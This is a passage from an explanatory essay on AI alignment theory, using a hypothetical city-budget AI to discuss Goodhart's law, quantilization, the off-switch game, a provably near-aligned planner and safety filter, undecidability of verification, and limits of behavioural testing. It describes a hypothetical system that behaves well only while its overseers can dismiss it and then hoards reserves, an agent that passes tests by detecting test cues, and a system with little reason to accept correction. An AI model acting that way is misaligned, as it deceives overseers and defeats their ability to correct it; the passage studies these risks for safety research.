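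Wang and Huang also argue that the omissions multiply as a system gets more tools, because tools interact. If every pair of city programmes can interact, 10 programmes have 55 aspects to check, one for each programme and one for each of the 45 pairs. A hundred programmes have 5,050. One measure per programme would cover 18% of the aspects with 10 programmes, but only 2% with 100. However, this calculation counts every aspect equally, and most pairs of programmes may hardly affect each other.

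### Why rare, very large errors matter most

How much harm a measure does also depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

Suppose the goal and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. A budget that scores 6 then has an expected true value of

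6 × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = 3

On average, half of a high score is error, so a budget that scores 12 has an expected true value of 6. Pursuing a higher score still helps, because the expected true value rises with it.

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution but less rare in a *heavy-tailed* one, and this can undo the benefit. Suppose half of all possible budgets have a true value of 3 and the other half have a true value of 0. The system keeps only budgets that score above a threshold. The table gives the average true value of the budgets it keeps for three kinds of error: a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential error that exceeds x with probability e<sup>−x</sup>, and a heavy-tailed error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ once x is above 1.

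| Lowest score kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 2.86 | 2.67 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 2.86 | 2.11 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 2.86 | 1.74 |

To score 30, a good budget needs an error of 27 and a bad one needs an error of 30. With normal errors, an error of 27 is so much more likely than one of 30 that nearly every high-scoring budget is good. With exponential errors, a good budget is 20 times as likely as a bad one to pass any high threshold, so raising the threshold further doesn't help. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 27 is only slightly more likely than one of 30, so the top scorers are close to a random sample. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar pattern for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under a heavy-tailed error, as selection gets stronger, the goal first rises and then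 falls back to the average it would have without selection.

Maximising the measure works better if the goal itself has a heavier tail than the error, because the highest scores then mostly come from truly excellent options. Otherwise the measure has to be very accurate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, narrowing the choice beyond about the top half of options can be counterproductive. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and it is hard to imagine a measure of welfare that accurate.

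In the cases so far, the worst outcome is that optimisation achieves nothing. But if the measure's error depends on the goal, optimisation can do unlimited harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors. Something similar seems plausible in government, where the budgets that look much better than they are may be the ones that hide a disaster.

They also simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user and is scored by a measure that underestimates how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 versions, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while another version reached 56,539. They built this toy model to illustrate the danger, but it does show that a good overall correlation is weak evidence that the version scoring highest on the measure will also do well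 on the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when the goal and the error depend on each other. If both are normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and the system keeps only options that score above a high threshold m, the expected goal is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

When the variances are equal, this is half of m whatever the covariance, so the earlier result of 3 for a score of 6 is fairly robust. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. In their heavy-tailed example, the largest errors occur where the goal is low, and maximising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster in that example when the error has a lighter tail. To predict whether maximising the measure will lower the goal, the council would therefore need to know where the large errors occur as well as how heavy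 the tail is, and twenty years of budgets may not contain a single large error.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Perhaps the council could avoid all this by writing a much more detailed objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how detailed it would have to be. They consider an objective that scores only outcomes, that the designer fixes in advance, and that a very capable system then maximises. The information it must contain about what people want, in bits, is at least

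D / p

D is roughly the number of bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome. That outcome may be impossible, so the objective also has to identify fallbacks. The number of fallbacks is about 1/p, where p is the highest chance that any particular outcome is attainable.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a system might need millions or billions of fallbacks. The bound is very sensitive to such guesses. If instead one outcome in a million is safe, the system should reach a safe one 99% of the time, and p is one in a billion, then in the simplest version of their model D is about 20 bits and the objective needs about 20 billion bits. That is about 65,000 yes-or-no answers from each of the city's 300,000 residents, far too many for a survey but not impossible to collect.

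The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Real values are more regular, since people who want a clinic on one street would usually accept it on the next. A second version of the theorem groups outcomes of equal value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays huge if similar outcomes are possible in the same circumstances. But if one group has enough different outcomes that at least one is nearly always attainable, p is close to 1 and the requirement shrinks to a few bits. The theorem shows how a fixed objective could fail when a very capable system pursues it, but whether a city's objective would fail this way depends on quantities nobody has measured.

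### Stopping early

Since the damage tends to come late, the system could optimise less. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information can do better than uninformed behaviour if the system pursues it weakly enough. They call this Goldilocks' law, but they prove only that a suitable objective and level of optimisation exist. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation.

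The health example partly supports them. The system should stop at 5 units, but its score rises smoothly past that point, so the council can't tell from the score when to stop it. The council would have to look at companionship, for instance by interviewing a few hundred people every year. Such interviews would be too slow and expensive to serve as the system's score, but the council could use them to decide when to stop, provided it knows what the score leaves out.

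Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse repeated correction of this kind. At each check, the person either switches the robot off or gives it a new score made up of the attributes that matter most then. Welfare is certain to rise if the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly between checks. Suppose the city starts with 2 units for health and 8 for companionship, and the system moves one unit a month to health. A council that checks after three months finds an even split and can stop there. After six months welfare is back where it started, and after seven it is lower. A faster system therefore needs more frequent checks. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

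### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor's proposal, *quantilization*, is another way to make the system less extreme. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines it as ranking a base set of options by expected score and then drawing one at random from the top fraction q.

Suppose the base set is 10,000 budgets that past councils might have passed. Five are disasters that happen to score extremely well. A maximiser picks the top scorer, which may well be one of the five. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks at random from the best 1,000, so its chance of disaster is at most 0.5%. At q = 1% the limit is 5%, and at q = 0.1% it is 50%. The quantilizer behaves more like a maximiser as q gets smaller. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related bound for an agent that picks at random among states with high observed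 rewards. The agent's average loss is close to zero if few states give false readings and the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

This can work well. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, a threshold of 4 keeps about half of all budgets, and a random choice among them has an average value of 2.95 out of a possible 3. But a 0.5% chance of disaster every year adds up to about 22% over fifty years. The base set also has to be fairly safe to begin with, and budgets that were safe in years of steady growth may not be in a recession. Finally, a quantilizer rarely picks anything far outside what people would have done anyway, which removes much of the reason for using a very capable system.

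### A system that is unsure what people want

The approaches above still give the system a score to pursue. In an *assistance game*, the system's goal is whatever the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The system has to learn it by asking the person and watching what they do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell used this idea in the *off-switch game* of 2016 to explain why a system might let people turn it off.

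Suppose the system thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the council and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying it out has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the system instead proposes the plan and lets the council stop it, a council that knows what it wants will stop the plan exactly when it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The system has a reason to let the council switch it off because a council that tries to do so probably knows something the system doesn't.

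This reason weakens if the council makes mistakes. If it decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than going ahead only if e is below 40%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, a system gains by deferring only if the council is less likely to be wrong than the system is. A system that is 95% sure of its plan therefore has no reason to defer to a council that errs 10% of the time.

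That might be acceptable if the system's confidence were justified, but it may not be. For example, a system might be able to learn any weight for health but have no concept of companionship. It could watch residents for years and become very sure of an objective that omits half of what they value. It would then have little reason to let the council correct it.

The argument also assumes that a single person controls the switch. Suppose a plan is worth 1 point to each of 200,000 residents and −10 points to each of the other 100,000. A majority would let it go ahead, although total welfare would fall by 800,000 points. If the system maximises total welfare, the majority's decision is poor evidence about what the system should do, and it may have reason to overrule the majority. Giving every resident a switch would block this plan, but it would also block almost any plan that makes someone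 worse off.

Learning from residents becomes harder too. A single person who wants help has little reason to mislead the system, but residents who compete for the same budget can gain by exaggerating their needs. Even if everyone were honest, the system would learn only what each resident wants, not how much one resident's loss should count against another's gain, which is the moral choice from the previous section.

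## A proof that an aligned AI government could exist, and what it assumes

Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the council has already made that moral choice by picking one of the power means as its social welfare function and setting a discount rate. They then work out how accurate a system's world model must be, and how many residents it must consult, for it to govern almost as well as possible. They object that, under existing measures of alignment, people treat a system as aligned until it misbehaves. One bad decision by a government could outweigh all the benefits of using the system, so they want a guarantee of alignment before it starts governing.

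### The city as a decision process

A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of repeated choice. At each step, the system picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's *social* version, a state describes the city and the situation of each of its 300,000 residents. An action is anything the council has delegated, such as passing a budget. The reward for an action is the expected social welfare of the state that follows.

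A decision rule then has the value

V = E[W<sub>1</sub> + γW<sub>2</sub> + γ²W<sub>3</sub> + …]

W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> are social welfare after the first and second decisions, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a system aligned if and only if its actions always maximise V. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, V ranges from 0 to 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10.

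No real system could meet this standard exactly, so the proof uses a weaker one. A decision rule is *probably approximately aligned* if, from any given state, its value is within ε of the best achievable value with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 1, the city may lose 1 point out of 10, which is like every year being 0.1 worse than it could have been. Because the rule must meet this standard from any state, the system that learned to hoard reserves fails the definition. It would have looked aligned through twenty years of growth, but it does badly in a recession.

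### Planning with simulated futures

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such a decision rule can exist by describing one. They adapt an algorithm by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng that requires exact information about how the world behaves and what each outcome is worth. The city's planner lacks this information, so it uses a world model and asks people what outcomes are worth.

For each budget on its list, the planner draws many possible next years from the world model. A random group of residents rates how well off they would be in each one. The planner uses the council's power mean to combine the ratings for each year, then averages across the years to get the budget's immediate value. To estimate later value, it draws more possible next years and repeats the procedure for every budget it could pass in each of them, down to a fixed depth. A budget's total value is its immediate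 value plus γ times the average value of the best continuation.

Suppose residents give the year after a tax cut an average rating of 0.7, and the best continuation from there is worth 6. The tax cut scores 0.7 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.1. A new clinic gets only 0.5 for the first year, but its best continuation is worth 7, so it scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8 and the planner builds the clinic.

This closes the gap between the written objective and the one the system pursues. Nobody trains the planner on examples, so training can't leave it with a goal like hoarding reserves. Its predictions can still be bad, so the theorem sets a condition on the world model. But the theorem doesn't address the gap between the written objective and what residents want. If their ratings overlook something that matters to them, the planner will trade it away, and the guarantee will still hold. The city also has to trust the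 world model, which in practice would probably be a trained AI system itself.

### How accurate the world model must be

Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure the world model's error by its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the truth:

D = Σ p(s) ln[p(s) / m(s)]

Here p(s) is the true probability that the next state is s, and m(s) is the probability the model assigns to it. D is zero if the two are equal for every state. It grows when the model assigns too little probability to states that occur, and it is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to a state that can occur.

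The theorem says that a probably approximately aligned decision rule exists if, for every state and every action,

D < ε²(1 − γ)<sup>6</sup> / (8ΔU²)

ΔU is the difference between the highest and lowest possible utility. With utilities from 0 to 1, γ = 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 1 out of 10, the limit is 1.25 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. If an event has a true chance of 50%, a model that puts it at 50.025% is at the limit. For an event with a true chance of 1%, the model can be wrong by at most about 0.005 percentage points. A model of a city's economy seems very unlikely to come close to this accuracy.

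The sixth power comes from how errors build up. A slightly wrong forecast of next year distorts the value of everything that follows, which can be worth up to 10. These distortions add up as the planner looks ahead, which contributes another factor of 10. The planner may then choose slightly wrongly in every future year, which contributes a third. Since D grows with the square of the error in the probabilities, a factor of 1,000 in the loss becomes a factor of a million in the limit on D.

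A council that cares more about the future needs an even better model. If it keeps the tolerated loss at a tenth of the maximum, the limit falls to about 10<sup>−9</sup> at a discount rate of 3% a year and to about 10<sup>−11</sup> at 1%. So the low discount rate that moral arguments favor makes the guarantee much harder to get.

Some of this strictness comes from the proof. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the older *simulation lemma*, in which the error in a decision rule's estimated value grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) shows that the best plan in a wrong simulator loses at most twice the simulator's error in value. Together, these results give a limit of about 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> in the same example, 400 times looser. The model could then predict 50.5% for an event with a 50% chance.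 *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) replaces the lemma's bound with a tight one, but the improvement matters mainly for bad models and would change little here.

Even 50.5% would be demanding, because the limit applies to every state and action, including ones the city has never seen. It covers every case because a planner that searches for the highest score will tend to find the places where its model is too optimistic, as in the cases of Goodhart's law above. A model that is accurate only on average would still have such places.

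### How many residents to ask

If the council uses the average, a small sample of residents is enough to rate one simulated state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove a bound on the sampling error for every power mean. The table applies this bound to a city of 300,000, with utilities between 0.01 and 1, and gives the sample size that guarantees an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence.

| Rule | Residents to ask |
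|---|---|
| Average | about 740 |
| Geometric mean | about 16,000 |
| Harmonic mean | about 297,000 |
| Minimum | 285,000 |

One person's answer can move the average only slightly, so the average of a random sample is close to the average of the city. The minimum may depend on a single person. A sample of 740 has a 0.25% chance of including her, and if it misses her, the other ratings may reveal nothing about how badly off she is. To be 95% sure of including her, the council has to ask 95% of the city. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore leave the minimum out of their theorems. The rules in between are covered, but the guarantee gets expensive as they give more weight to the worst-off. (The figure for the harmonic mean is a sufficient number, and a smaller sample might well do.)

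The whole planner needs far more than one good sample, because its ratings must be accurate throughout a huge tree of simulated futures. In the running example, with ten possible budgets, a 5% chance of failure and a perfect world model, the proof's formulas have the planner look 64 steps ahead. It draws about 800 million possible next years each time it estimates a budget's immediate value, and it consults all but about 60 of the city's residents. The tree contains more than 10<sup>700</sup> simulated states, so the planner exists mathematically but nobody could run it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call it *computable* because the amount of work doesn't depend on how many states the city could be in, and they say they are not yet concerned with efficiency.

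### A filter for a system nobody understands

Berdoz and Wattenhofer themselves doubt that the planner could be a primary tool for social decisions. They suggest a second use for it: checking actions proposed by a *black box*, a system whose workings nobody understands, such as one built on a large language model. A filter blocks each proposed action unless the planner's estimates show that it is safe.

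An action is safe in their sense if the best possible future after it has an expected value of at least ω, a floor that the council chooses. The filter allows an action only if its estimated value is at least

γω + U<sub>max</sub> + α

An action's value is next year's welfare plus γ times the value of the best future after that. Next year's welfare can't exceed U<sub>max</sub>, the highest possible utility. If an action's value is above γω + U<sub>max</sub>, the future after next year must therefore be worth more than ω, so a reckless budget can't pass just because next year's welfare would be high. The margin α covers errors in the world model and the sampling.

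With a floor of 5 out of 10, the first two terms are 4.5 and 1. A model error of 0.001 adds 4.47, which brings the minimum estimated value for an action to 9.97 out of 10. Almost no action would pass, even before the filter adds anything for sampling error. The table shows how the threshold depends on the model and compares the threshold with the planner's possible loss if it governed by itself.

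| Model error D | Model's estimate for a 50% event | Value needed to pass | Planner's possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 50.025% | 5.55 | 1 |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 50.2% | 5.95 | 8.9 |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 50.7% | 6.91 | no guarantee |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 52.2% | 9.97 | no guarantee |

So the filter can still be useful when the guarantee for the planner is worthless. The filter is also stricter than necessary. If two forecasts of an event differ by 2 percentage points, the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the event can differ by at most 0.02, but the inequality in the proof allows 0.04. Removing this slack would lower the threshold in the last row to 7.74. With a worse model, the filter would still block everything. A commenter on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes checking AI systems against a world model, argues that software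 has the same problem, since no code would ever run if the model couldn't tell safe code from code with an unknown security hole.

When the filter blocks some of the black box's actions, the probabilities of the others have to be scaled up to add to 1, by dividing each by Π, the total probability that the black box gave to the allowed actions. The paper by Berdoz and Wattenhofer divides by 1 − Π instead, which must be a slip. If the black box chose among three budgets with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and the filter blocked the first, Π would be 40%. Dividing by Π gives the other two 50% each, whereas the printed formula gives them 33% each and leaves a third of the probability unassigned. The slip doesn't affect the safety result, which depends only on which actions are allowed.

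Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition of a safe system requires only that a good future remain *reachable*. An online summary of their work overstates this, describing a safe system as one whose every action keeps social welfare above a threshold. Imagine a black box that gives residents a welfare of 0.2 every year but always leaves the city in a condition from which the best decisions could achieve a value of 9. Each of its actions has a value of 0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3, so with a good enough model they all pass a filter with a floor of 5. Yet residents get a value of only 2, year after year. The filter can stop a system with a hidden objective from ruining the city's prospects, but it can't make the system pursue the good outcomes that remain reachable.

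The floor also applies to an expected value, so an action with equal chances of leading to a perfect future or a worthless one meets a floor of 5. If no action passes, the system stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer regard this as acceptable because the city is then, with high probability, not yet in a disastrous state. But a city without a new budget still has to do something, and continuing last year's budget is also a decision, one that may have just failed the filter.

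### Whether a city could meet the assumptions

Both results depend on the model's error. Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that nobody can measure this exactly without knowing the true probabilities, and they suggest a cautious estimate instead. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) proves that no method can reliably estimate the divergence from samples unless the ratio between the two sets of probabilities is bounded. According to *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016), this holds even with only two possible outcomes. If a flood has a one-in-a-million chance each year and the model treats it as impossible, the model's error is infinite, but twenty years of records would almost certainly show no flood whether the true chance was one in a million or zero.

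The modellers can avoid infinite errors by giving every outcome some minimum probability, but they would still need far more data than the city produces. Checking a 50% forecast to within 0.025 percentage points takes about 4 million observations of the same decision in the same situation, and the city passes one budget a year. A cautious estimate would therefore have to rely mostly on theory about how cities work, or be so cautious that the filter blocks everything.

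The proof also assumes that residents' preferences don't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong if they do. In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, but if exposed, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment accepts a score of −100 for the first exposure because each later one earns +100. Judging outcomes only by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one.

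Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner is closer to using initial preferences, since today's residents rate the simulated futures. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each one either rewards unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that in many settings it should do nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

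Residents must also be able to judge a whole social state. Taken literally, this means understanding the circumstances of 300,000 people in a future year. In practice, residents would have to rate a summary. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list this requirement as a limitation and suggest extending the model to people who see only part of the state.

AI stand-ins could in principle do some of the rating. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate language model for each of 21 American survey respondents, 18 Swiss parliamentary candidates and six German parties. They rewarded each model for matching the answers its person or party had given, then tested it on new questions. Their score gave each possible answer equal weight, however common it was. The best method scored 45% for the Americans, where random guessing scores 33%, and 71%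 for the Swiss, where guessing scores 50%. The Swiss stand-ins were more conservative on average than the candidates they imitated.

These models were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. But predicting a yes or a no is much easier than predicting how someone would rate an entire simulated city. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) also builds political stand-ins, for parties, and recommends using them to aid collective reasoning rather than to replace representation, which seems the more sensible use for now.

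The proof also assumes that people report their ratings honestly. If 740 residents rate a plan, one who answers 0 instead of 0.6 lowers the average by less than 0.001. But if a tenth of the city agrees to do this, the average falls by about 0.06, which is more than the sampling error the council was trying to avoid. Choosing raters at random doesn't help, because the group will also make up about a tenth of the sample. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's appendix cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that when people submit only rankings of three or more options, any method of picking a winner that gives nobody a reason to misreport must make someone a dictator. Ratings carry more information than rankings, but people can still gain by exaggerating them.

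Finally, the system can take only actions from a finite list, and the world model must cover all of them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer require this because nobody could vouch for a system that can do things with unknown consequences. The list can be very long. For example, a budget with 100 items and ten possible amounts for each has 10<sup>100</sup> versions. The council can shorten the list by delegating fewer choices.

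Actions that nobody thought to list are harder cases. If the system also writes the explanation that accompanies its budget, the wording may change what residents believe and how they rate the next plan. A filter that checks only budgets would not examine that explanation.

The theorem has had little direct follow-up. Berdoz's list of *publications* contained no sequel by the spring of 2026, although it included work on protecting voting-advice websites from manipulation, which is relevant to the honesty of ratings. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that certain resources are enough for near-alignment. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* looks for lower bounds on a related problem, asking how much communication any method would need for many agents with many objectives to approximately agree. A similar lower bound for the city's problem would show how much of the planner's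 enormous resource requirements is unavoidable and how much comes from this particular proof.

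## What proofs and tests can establish about a system's objective

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner follows a procedure that anyone can read. A real city would more likely buy a trained system and then have to find out what objective it pursues. The city council could study the system's code and try to prove that it behaves well, or it could test the system and draw conclusions from its behavior. No general method can answer some questions about code, and answering others takes far too much computing. Testing is limited because systems with different objectives can behave in the same way. Of these problems, a faster computer would help only with the amount of computing needed.

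### Why no checker works for every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the *halting problem* is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. "Never passes a budget that harms residents" is such a property, so by *Rice's theorem* no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it.

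Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They assume that the council has already solved the problem of specification and owns a *judge*, a function that correctly marks any output as acceptable or not. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a verifier exists that reads the code of any program and always reports correctly whether all of the program's outputs would pass the judge.
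2. Someone writes a budget program that contains a copy of this verifier and runs it on the budget program's own code.
3. If the verifier reports that the program is aligned, the program passes a ruinous budget. If the verifier reports that it is misaligned, the program passes only good ones.
4. The verifier is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) made a similar argument earlier about deciding whether an AI system would harm people.

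Rice's theorem rules out a checker for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program. A program that contradicts its own verifier is also unusual. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. This offers limited reassurance, because adversarial programs are the ones a council would most want to catch.

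Pérez-Acle also shows that what the council can verify depends on the kind of rule. If a program violates a prohibition, such as never raiding the pension fund, running it for long enough will reveal the violation, but no amount of running can prove that a program will never violate the prohibition. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and raid the fund if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem, because any reliable rulebook of n bits fails to approve some harmless program of about n bits.

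Open-ended duties are even harder to verify. If every housing application must eventually get an answer, finite evidence cannot, in general, confirm either compliance or violation. An applicant who has waited ten years might get an answer tomorrow, and answering one applicant does not show that the next will get an answer. A thirty-day deadline would at least make violations easy to confirm. Limiting the program's total running time makes every rule checkable, but Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must run for nearly the full time limit on some programs.

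### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues respond to their own impossibility result by restricting the kinds of systems considered. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If it reads L bits, it has 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs, and the council could in principle run the judge on the output for each one. Instead, the council could attach the judge to the network and replace any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. Or engineers could build the whole system from approved parts, using only operations that preserve the property they want.

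These results may not hold for an AI agent, which runs a network, acts, observes the outcome and runs the network again, with no guarantee that the loop ends. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the loop to stop with a counter, or giving the agent an objective with a time penalty that eventually exceeds any possible reward. They acknowledge that this makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned.

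Requiring a program to stop is also not enough to make its safety checkable. A program might read a report of n pages, work on a puzzle for n steps, and raid the pension fund if it has solved the puzzle by then. It always stops, but it is safe for reports of every length only if the puzzle has no solution. A general method for checking such programs would therefore have to solve the halting problem, so the council has to limit the size of the inputs too.

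In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that an advanced system would rewrite itself. He accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked, but proves that no algorithm can determine for every system whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would also need checking. He concludes that a system's certificate can remain valid automatically only if the system has stopped changing.

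The city could cope with this by freezing the system and checking each new version before installing it. That would be expensive, and a frozen system couldn't learn from a recession while the recession was happening.

### What checking costs

Checking every possible input quickly becomes impossible as a system reads more facts. If the budget system reads 40 yes-or-no facts about the city, there are about a trillion combinations. A computer that checks a million a second finishes in 13 days. With 60 facts, it needs more than 36,000 years. A system that reads ordinary documents takes in far more information than 60 yes-or-no facts.

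Some methods avoid trying every input, but theorems limit them too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several of these theorems. For networks built from a common simple unit called a ReLU, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, and every known method for such problems can take exponentially longer as the network grows. For one simplified kind of transformer, the architecture behind language models, the task is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory it needs can grow exponentially.

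These results describe the hardest cases. Suppose the last step of a network replaces any tax rate above 5% with 5%. Anyone can then prove that the rate never exceeds 5%, however large and obscure the rest of the network is. Großmann notes that the theorems do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Yao (2025), however, argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying safety stays intractable even if one tolerates some error, and he combines this with other arguments to conclude that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. But his analysis concerns systems flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers on a large set of inputs, and engineers can add a cap like the one on taxes to such a system.

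### Objectives that fit the same behaviour

Even with unlimited computing power, the council couldn't determine a system's objective from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) builds on this result. If a set of budgets maximises welfare W, it also maximises 2W and W + 10. Those differences are harmless, but the same budgets are also optimal for an objective that scores every outcome as zero. A system with that objective could pass good budgets for years without having any reason to continue.

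Inferring what *residents* want is harder, because people pursue their aims imperfectly. A resident who never sees a doctor may care little about her health, or she may be afraid of bad news. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour does not settle such questions without assumptions about how people fall short of their goals.

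The worry with the city's AI is that two objectives could lead to the same budgets now and different ones later. Suppose version A always pursues residents' welfare, while version B does so only as long as the council can dismiss it, and then hoards reserves. B may have worked out that good budgets keep it in office, or training may have left it with habits that happen to depend on the council's presence.

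*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves this as a theorem. The theorem allows for *evaluation awareness*, in which a system behaves differently because it detects cues that it is being tested. It assumes that the tests cover finitely many situations, and that two possible systems act alike in all of them but differ elsewhere. Every test result then has the same probability whichever system the council has, so no analysis of the results can tell the two apart. Passing the tests shows only that a system belongs to a class whose members behave alike under test.

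The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows from the assumption that such a pair exists. Still, the theorem is useful for understanding what further testing would achieve. Suppose the council initially assigns a 60% chance to version A, 10% to version B, and 30% to a version C that hoards from the first day. A good test record rules out C, which raises the chance of A to 86% but also raises the chance of B to 14%. Another thousand tests of the same kind would not change either figure.

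In Santos-Grueiro's illustration, an agent has to cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. An agent that takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails, and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava, passes every test.

The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real use. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound on how much this helps:

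V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability in real use. I measures how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test or in real use, if both are equally likely beforehand. If the system's only clue is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.1. The system could then behave perfectly in tests and do something ruinous up to a tenth of the time in real use.

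Version B's behavior depends on whether it thinks the council can still dismiss it. The council could test this by forging documents that announce its own abolition, but a system that reads the news or the city's own files might notice the forgery. Evidence from inside the system could also distinguish A from B, and audits of trained models try to find such evidence.

### Short tests that work under strong assumptions

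Brown and colleagues ask when a short "driver's test" can verify that a robot shares a person's values. They count the robot as aligned if every behavior that is optimal for its objective is also optimal for the person's, so the test doesn't have to identify the robot's exact objective. If the person's objective is W, a robot with objective 2W counts as aligned, but a robot whose objective is zero everywhere does not, because every behavior is optimal for it.

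If a robot acts rationally on some reward function, and that function is a weighted sum of features that the person also uses, then each question about which of two courses of action the robot prefers rules out some combinations of weights. With the right questions, only combinations aligned with the person's reward function remain. In one small world, the person gives 50 points for reaching a green goal and takes away 1 for each white square and 50 for each blue square, which is water. Two questions are enough to verify alignment in this world. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more white squares, and the other checks that it would rather cross white squares than water.

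In a driving simulation with artificial human preferences, one six-question test classified every robot correctly. A pilot using real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy. Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can cover infinitely many environments with the same states and reward, up to a small tolerated error. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

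Whether a test can detect version B depends heavily on the test's assumptions. B's objective depends on whether the council can dismiss B. No question will cover this unless it is among the shared features. If it is, a question about budgets after the council's abolition would expose B, provided that B answers truthfully. Brown and colleagues find that exact verification is impossible when the tester can only watch a robot's actions, since the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same situation.

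### Guaranteed safe AI

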